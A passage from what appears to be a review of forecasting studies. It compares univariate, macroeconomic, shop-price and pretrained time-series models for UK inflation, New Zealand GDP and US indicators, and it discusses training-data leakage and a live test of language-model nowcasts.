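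| New Zealand GDP and three industries, pretrained against simple models | 12 quarters (2017–2019), 12 (2020–2022), 7 (2023 to 2024 Q3) | Moirai first, ARIMA fourth of nine | Moirai first, ARIMA eighth after 2022 | DM tests in each sub-period |
| 120 US series, pretrained against econometric models | 420 months (1985–2019), 36 (2020–2022) | Best pretrained models about level with a VAR and a factor model | Pretrained models relatively better | Tests against an AR(1) for selected series |
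| 16 US indicators, language models against professionals | Six months, live | No score | Best language model level with the professional consensus | No comparison between periods |

### UK inflation

Chen and colleagues compare three forecasts of monthly UK consumer price inflation, at horizons from one to 24 months. The first is univariate. Each month, they choose the method that has recently been most accurate from a family of seasonal autoregressive models and a simple average of the last 12 months. The second forecast uses 36 monthly series, such as wages, exchange rates and energy prices. The third uses about 90,000 price quotes a month that statisticians collect from shops. Its inputs are the share of prices that did not change in each of 11 spending categories and a summary of the distribution of the other price changes. With 12 months of lags, each forecast uses 1,452 numbers.

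The second and third forecasts come from boosted regression trees, which fit each new tree to the errors of the trees before it. All three methods use only the latest ten years of data available at each forecast date. The table gives mean absolute errors in percentage points of monthly inflation.

| Horizon in months | Univariate, 2015–19 | Macro data, 2015–19 | Shop prices, 2015–19 | Univariate, 2020–24 | Macro data, 2020–24 | Shop prices, 2020–24 |
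|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.136 | 0.171 | 0.185 | 0.392 | 0.361 | 0.358 |
| 6 | 0.150 | 0.168 | 0.180 | 0.427 | 0.422 | 0.340 |
| 12 | 0.156 | 0.188 | 0.176 | 0.424 | 0.466 | 0.416 |
| 20 | 0.167 | 0.206 | 0.212 | 0.471 | 0.417 | 0.427 |
| 23 | 0.169 | 0.178 | 0.231 | 0.706 | 0.411 | 0.428 |

One month ahead, the forecast from macroeconomic data had a 25% larger error than the univariate forecast in 2015–2019 and an 8% smaller error in 2020–2024. In percentage points, though, its earlier disadvantage (0.034) was slightly larger than its later advantage (0.031). Over all 119 months, the univariate forecast had a slightly smaller error, at 0.263 against 0.265. Someone who gives errors in both periods equal weight would therefore have gained nothing at this horizon by using the macroeconomic forecast throughout instead of the univariate one.

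The largest gain from macroeconomic data, 42%, is at a horizon of 23 months, mostly because the univariate benchmark does badly there. Between horizons of 20 and 23 months, the benchmark's error rises from 0.471 to 0.706, while the error of the macroeconomic forecast hardly changes. The 23-month forecasts for 2023 and 2024 were made from February 2021 to December 2022, when inflation was mostly rising, and the univariate model probably projected those high rates forward. Chen and colleagues describe the same mistake at a horizon of 12 months.

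Fifty-nine months also contain fewer than three non-overlapping 23-month forecasts. The effective sample may be somewhat larger, because each forecast is of inflation in a single month rather than the total rise in prices over 23 months. But all the forecasts that produced the gain cover the same surge in inflation and its end.

Neither the univariate forecast nor the shop-price forecast captured the inflation surge twelve months ahead. The shop-price forecast did better afterwards, in 2023 and 2024, when it projected a gradual decline. At the very end of the sample, when inflation was calm, the univariate model started to do better again.

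### Searching for the months in which a model was better

To test whether the richer forecasts were ever better, Chen and colleagues developed what they call a scan test. Let $D_t$ be the benchmark's absolute error minus the rival's in month $t$, so that positive values favour the rival. Under the hypothesis, the expected value of $D_t$ is never positive, in any month or at any horizon. For every run $I$ of 6 to 12 consecutive months from January 2007 to November 2024, they calculate

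$$T_I = \frac{\sum_{t\in I} D_t}{|I|^{0.4}\;Q_I^{0.1}},$$

where $|I|$ is the number of months in the run and $Q_I$ is the sum of squared deviations of $D_t$ from its average there. The test statistic is the largest $T_I$ over 1,449 runs and 24 horizons, which makes 34,776 combinations from 215 months of data. A bootstrap repeats the whole search on randomised data, so the p-value allows for the number of combinations.

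The exponent on $Q_I$ is a compromise for short samples. An ordinary t-statistic would use an exponent of 0.5 and no separate term for the length of the run. But with at most 12 months in a run, the variance estimate is so unreliable that larger exponents led to too many false rejections in simulations.

The scan test favours both macroeconomic data (p = 0.037) and shop prices (p = 0.041) over the univariate model. Each result is evidence that the forecast using the extra data was better in some run of months at some horizon. Only the separate scores, not the p-values, suggest that these runs fell in the years after 2020.

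Chen and colleagues also tested average accuracy over 2007–2024. The result was significant at the 5% level for macroeconomic data (p = 0.024) but not for shop prices (p = 0.152). They count one forecast as better than another if either test is significant at that level, so the chance of a false positive in a single comparison can be as high as 10%.

Another reason to discount the shop-price model's lead a little is that its designers may have chosen the published version after seeing the scores. That version beat the univariate model by about 13% on average after 2020. Four alternatives, which summarise the price quotes differently, all did worse than the published version in those years, by between 3 and 9 percentage points. If the designers knew these scores when they chose, part of the 13% gain is luck from picking the best of five versions.

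### A combination that follows the ranking

Knowing that rankings change is useful only to a forecaster who can respond in time. Chen and colleagues do this without dating the crisis at all. They average the three forecasts with weights that depend on past errors. For each horizon, when the outcome for month $t$ arrives, the weight of forecast $k$ becomes proportional to

$$\left(0.98\,v_{t-1}^{k} + \frac{0.02}{3}\right)e^{-0.5\,|e_t^k|},$$

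where $v_{t-1}^k$ is its previous weight and $e_t^k$ its latest error. A forecast that misses by 0.4 points more than another loses about 18% of its weight relative to the other. The first term shares out 2% of the total weight equally each month, so a forecast that did badly for years can recover once it starts to do well.

In 2015–2019, the combination's errors were on average 1.2% larger than the univariate model's. In 2020–2024, they were smaller at all 24 horizons, by 16% on average. For forecasts six months ahead, the average weight on the shop-price forecast rose from 0.21 to 0.41. The weights adjust slowly at long horizons because the forecaster learns the size of an error only a year or two after making the forecast.

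A single boosted-tree model with all the predictors had errors about 20% larger than the combination's in the calm years and 4% larger afterwards. This suggests that the extra data reduced accuracy in calm years mainly because the algorithm fitted noise.

Chen and colleagues then removed the shop-price forecast from the combination to see what it contributed. In 2015–2019, the forecast made no difference on average (p = 0.548 for an improvement). In 2020–2024, it reduced the error by 2.9% (p = 0.001). A gain this small can be significant over 59 months because the combinations with and without the shop-price forecast are otherwise largely the same, so their errors are highly correlated. Averaging over 24 horizons reduces the noise further. The calculation treats the months as independent, after a preliminary test found no sign of correlation between them, but 59 months is a short period for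 detecting any.

### Pretrained forecasters in New Zealand

The methods in the UK study learn only from UK data up to the forecast date. A pretrained forecaster has learned from millions of other series, such as electricity use, web traffic, retail sales and economic statistics. It usually cuts each series into short segments or codes the values as symbols, then learns to predict what comes next, much as a language model predicts the next word. A user can then give it the history of a new series and get a forecast immediately, without re-estimating the model. Researchers call this zero-shot forecasting.

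Jetwiriyanon and colleagues tested seven pretrained models on one-quarter-ahead forecasts of New Zealand's GDP and the output of its primary industries, goods producers and services. The models were three sizes of Salesforce's Moirai, three sizes of Amazon's Chronos, and Nixtla's TimeGPT. The study compared them with the no-change forecast and with ARIMA, an autoregressive model whose form a program chooses. The first rows of the table give mean ranks by RMSE over the four series, from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). The last two rows count the differences significant at the 5% level among 24 comparisons, which pair each Moirai model with the no-change forecast and with ARIMA on each series.

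| | 2017–2019 | 2020–2022 | 2023 to 2024 Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moirai, middle size | 1.75 | 1.5 | 2.75 |
| ARIMA | 4.25 | 6.5 | 7.75 |
| No change | 7.25 | 9 | 4.25 |
| TimeGPT | 7.75 | 7.25 | 8.75 |
| Significant, original DM test | 18 | 8 | 3 |
| Significant, Harvey-Leybourne-Newbold correction | 9 | 1 | 0 |

The published p-values come from the original DM test with normal critical values, and the last row shows the results after the short-sample correction. Only nine of the 18 significant results in the calm period remain significant after the correction. No comparison for Chronos or TimeGPT was significant in any sub-period, even before the correction.

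The counts fell even where Moirai kept its lead. For goods producers, the MSFE of the middle-sized Moirai model relative to the no-change forecast was 0.07 in the calm period, 0.07 in 2020–2022 and 0.10 afterwards, with p-values of 0.024, 0.072 and 0.125. The first two periods have the same number of quarters, but a few enormous loss differentials in 2020–2022 inflated the standard error. The last period has only seven quarters.

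The way growth is measured helps explain why the simple models changed rank. The series are growth rates over four quarters, so a sudden fall in output lowers growth for a year and then raises it when the fall drops out of the comparison. The no-change forecast misses both turns, which is partly why it came last on all four series in 2020–2022.

A relative MSFE of 0.07 is harder to explain. Over the whole sample, the largest Moirai model's RMSE was between 39% and 47% of ARIMA's for the three industries. In the US study by Carriero and colleagues, an earlier version of the same model had a median RMSE of 99.9% of an AR(1)'s one month ahead, and 70% on the best of 120 series. The data frequency and benchmarks differ, but it seems unlikely that a model that only matched an autoregression on typical US data could more than halve ARIMA's errors in New Zealand by skill alone. Jetwiriyanon and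 colleagues acknowledge that the training data may have included series from the field they tested.

They also compared the middle-sized Moirai model with two of the Reserve Bank of New Zealand's GDP models, from the first quarter of 2009 to the first quarter of 2019. Moirai's RMSE was 0.27, against 0.49 and 0.63 for the bank's models. They conclude that the three are comparable because the differences are not significant. But the reported p-values are from tests of each model against ARIMA, which don't show whether Moirai's lead over the bank's models was significant.

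### Pretrained forecasters on US data

Carriero and colleagues tested forecasts over a much longer calm period, from January 1985 to December 2019. Of the six pretrained families they tried, only Moirai, Chronos and Google's TimesFM could compete with an AR(1). One month ahead, the median relative RMSE over 120 series, with the AR(1) as the benchmark, was 0.961 for Chronos, 0.965 for a factor model, 0.983 for a Bayesian VAR and 1.014 for TimesFM. A year ahead, all four were within about 1% of the AR(1).

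Some forecasts were much worse than the averages suggest. On one series, the pretrained model Lag-Llama had an RMSE seven times the AR(1)'s, while the VAR was never more than 16% worse than the AR(1) at any reported horizon. Most models forecast interest and exchange rates worse than the AR(1) did, but all of them did fairly well on the labour market.

They report that the pretrained models did relatively better from January 2020 to December 2022, but warn that these models' training data include the pandemic.

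### How later data leak into a forecast

In a fair test, a forecast made in April 2020 uses only information available at that time. The econometric models in these studies meet that condition because researchers re-estimate them at every forecast date on the data up to then. A pretrained model's parameters are fixed, so a model trained in 2024 forecasts May 2020 with parameters that already reflect that month and the four years after it. Economists call this leakage, or look-ahead bias.

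The most direct form is memorisation. Carriero and colleagues report that the training data for Moirai, Lag-Llama and IBM's TTM include a large part of the US database they use for the test. A model could still recognise a series if the dates were removed from the input. For example, the jump in US unemployment in April 2020 is unlike anything else in that series.

Leakage can also happen when the tested series was never in the training data. Thousands of other series collapsed in the spring of 2020 and rebounded within months, and a model trained on them will tend to forecast a quick rebound after a sudden collapse. Nobody had such examples in May 2020, which is why Schorfheide and Song's VAR projected a long slump.

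A little arithmetic shows how strongly even a faint memory affects the scores. Let $e_t$ be the error a model would have made with only the data of the time, and suppose that leakage removes a share $\kappa$ of it. The error becomes $(1-\kappa)e_t$, and the MSFE relative to the honest version is

$$r = (1-\kappa)^2.$$

If $\kappa$ is 0.2, the relative MSFE is 0.64, which most forecasters would consider a large gain. The leaked version also beats the version without the leak every month, so a sign test finds the difference significant after six months. Formal tests of equal accuracy do not guard against leaks, because they only test whether a difference is too large to be chance, and the advantage from a leak is systematic.

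Leakage probably improves a model's score more for 2020 than for a calm period. In calm months, a series stays close to its recent average, so a model has little distinctive to memorize, whereas the lockdown months are unlike anything else in the data. If $\kappa$ is zero in calm months and 0.3 in the crisis, a pretrained model that without leakage would be no better than its benchmark will score 1 before 2020 and 0.49 during the crisis. A model that copes well with shocks could produce the same scores.

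Carriero and colleagues could not retrain the pretrained models on older data, because of the cost and because the training data are undated. Instead, they let the econometric models use later data too. They estimated the VAR and the factor model once, on all data to December 2022, and scored them again on 1985–2019. Both then beat the AR(1) on most series and horizons and were clearly better than the pretrained models. The two groups had been about level when the econometric models were estimated only on data from before each forecast.

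The experiment exaggerates the effect of hindsight, because a VAR with six lags of 120 series has 721 coefficients in each equation and can fit much of the noise in a test period it has already seen. A pretrained model spreads its parameters over a vast number of unrelated series and may retain less information about any one of them. The experiment still shows that hindsight alone can change a ranking, and it did so in a test period that ended before the pandemic.

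Possible leakage also casts doubt on some of the pretrained models' best results from earlier crises. For US housing series a year ahead, TimesFM had a median relative RMSE of 0.555, compared with 0.862 for the VAR and 0.886 for Chronos. Carriero and colleagues attribute this to the model's ability to anticipate the housing collapse of 2007–09. But Google released TimesFM in 2024, so its training data may have included the collapse. Leakage would also produce an unusually good forecast of a famous crash, with a lead that grows as the horizon lengthens.

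Newer models raise the same difficulty. In the paper's comparison of model generations, Chronos-2, the successor to Chronos, had the lowest median error at every reported horizon, which the paper presents as genuine progress. That may well be right, since Amazon trained Chronos-2 largely on artificial series, which cannot contain the test answers in the way real series can. But the test period still ends in 2019, years before the model was built.

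### Waiting for new data

Only outcomes later than a model's training data are free of leakage. Alam and colleagues' test of ChatGPT on US inflation suggests that telling a language model to ignore what it learned in training does not work reliably.

None of the scored months in the US study is clean, meaning later than the release of the pretrained models, because the models date from February to May 2024 and the test data end in December 2022. In the New Zealand study, at most two of the 31 quarters in the three sub-periods are clean.

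Testing the 2024 models on every month from June 2024 to October 2026 would give a researcher 29 months, but it takes about 196 independent forecasts to reliably detect an advantage of 0.2 standard deviations. Researchers would also have to start collecting test months again for each new model. The 29 months also include no lockdown. A clean test on 2020 would require a pretrained model whose training data stop in 2019. Building one would require dated training data and enough computing power.

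### A live test of language models

Zhao and colleagues avoid leakage by collecting forecasts before the official figures are published, because a model with web access could look up the answers in a test on past data. For six months, they had four language models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two sizes of Qwen3) search the web and estimate 16 US indicators every hour, including GDP, consumer prices, payrolls and housing starts. For each indicator, the estimates began in the last week of the month in question and stopped when the official figure appeared. As a check, Zhao and colleagues continued the estimates for five days after publication, and the estimates moved straight to the published value.

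To combine 16 indicators, they use the reaction of share prices. Let $X_i$ be the published figure, $X_i^c$ the median forecast of the economists whom the news service Bloomberg surveys, and $\sigma_i$ the usual size of a surprise. From past data, they estimate how much a surprise of one $\sigma_i$ moves US share prices around the announcement, and call this $\beta_i$. A language model's estimate $\hat X_i$ then implies a share price movement

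$$\hat r_i = \beta_i\,\frac{\hat X_i - X_i^c}{\sigma_i}.$$

The score compares these with the actual movements $r_i$:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum r_i^2 - \sum (r_i-\hat r_i)^2}{\sum r_i^2 + \sum (r_i-\hat r_i)^2}.$$

A positive score means the model's estimates explain share price movements better than the consensus does. GPT-5, the best of the four, tied with the consensus overall, and results varied widely between indicators.

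A model that repeated the consensus would score exactly zero, so a tie could result from copying. Zhao and colleagues looked for copying in three ways and found no evidence of it. The score is also a noisy measure of accuracy, because share prices move for other reasons even in the half hour around an announcement. If surprises explained 20% of the variance of these movements, a model that knew every figure in advance would score only 0.11.

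There is much less evidence than the number of estimates suggests. Hourly estimates over two weeks total 336, but all of them are judged against a single published figure. Six months include about six figures for each monthly indicator and two for quarterly GDP, so there is very little evidence for a claim about any one indicator. A second measure, the return from betting a dollar an hour on each estimate at prediction market prices, has the same weakness because all the bets on one release depend on the same figure. On this measure, several of the language models were competitive with nowcasts from the regional Federal Reserve banks for GDP and unemployment.

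Any lead the language models have over the study's statistical baseline also partly reflects newer information. Zhao and colleagues fit that baseline, an automatic ARIMA, once at the start of each forecasting window, whereas the language models can read news until the last hour. The Bloomberg survey is a fairer comparison because it collects its forecasts in the final week before publication.

### Ranking changes that recur

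In several studies with different data and methods, richer models improved relative to simple ones after a shock. This happened for UK inflation with two different sets of predictors, and for euro area GDP, where a factor model forecast worse than the historical mean in expansions but better in recessions. Huber and colleagues found that the advantage of regression trees over a linear VAR grew when they added the first half of 2020. Most of this evidence comes from a single event, the pandemic, but the euro area result already held for the recessions of 2008–09 and 2011–13, which makes it the best supported of the changes.

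There is also good reason to expect extra predictors to help more after a large shock. When a series stays near its average, they have little to explain, and estimating their effects adds error. After a large shock, they contain information that is not yet in the series' own past. Chen and colleagues argue from economic theory that after small shocks, the history of the main economic aggregates contains nearly all the information useful for forecasting shop-price inflation, but after large ones, the number of firms close to changing their prices also matters.

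The evidence that simple models do better again as conditions settle is weaker. The univariate model of UK inflation regained some of its relative accuracy at the end of 2024, and the no-change forecast in New Zealand rose from last place to fourth after 2022. Both observations are based on only a few months or quarters.

Pretrained models improved after 2020 in the US data but not clearly in the New Zealand data, where Moirai led in every period and TimeGPT stayed near the bottom. Leakage would produce the same improvement, so the US result is weak evidence of how these models would handle a new shock.

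Each of the other changes has been found only once so far. Forecasts from shop prices beat those from macroeconomic data at 6 of 24 horizons before 2020 and at 14 afterwards. For the G7 countries in 2020–2023, ranges based on the IMF's forecasts did better than those from simple models when forecasting growth but worse when forecasting inflation. The study of Chinese prices is too small to establish any change between its two sub-periods. In New Zealand, ARIMA fell from fourth place to eighth, but the test covered only seven quarters and nine models, several with very similar errors, so the middle rankings would change by chance alone.
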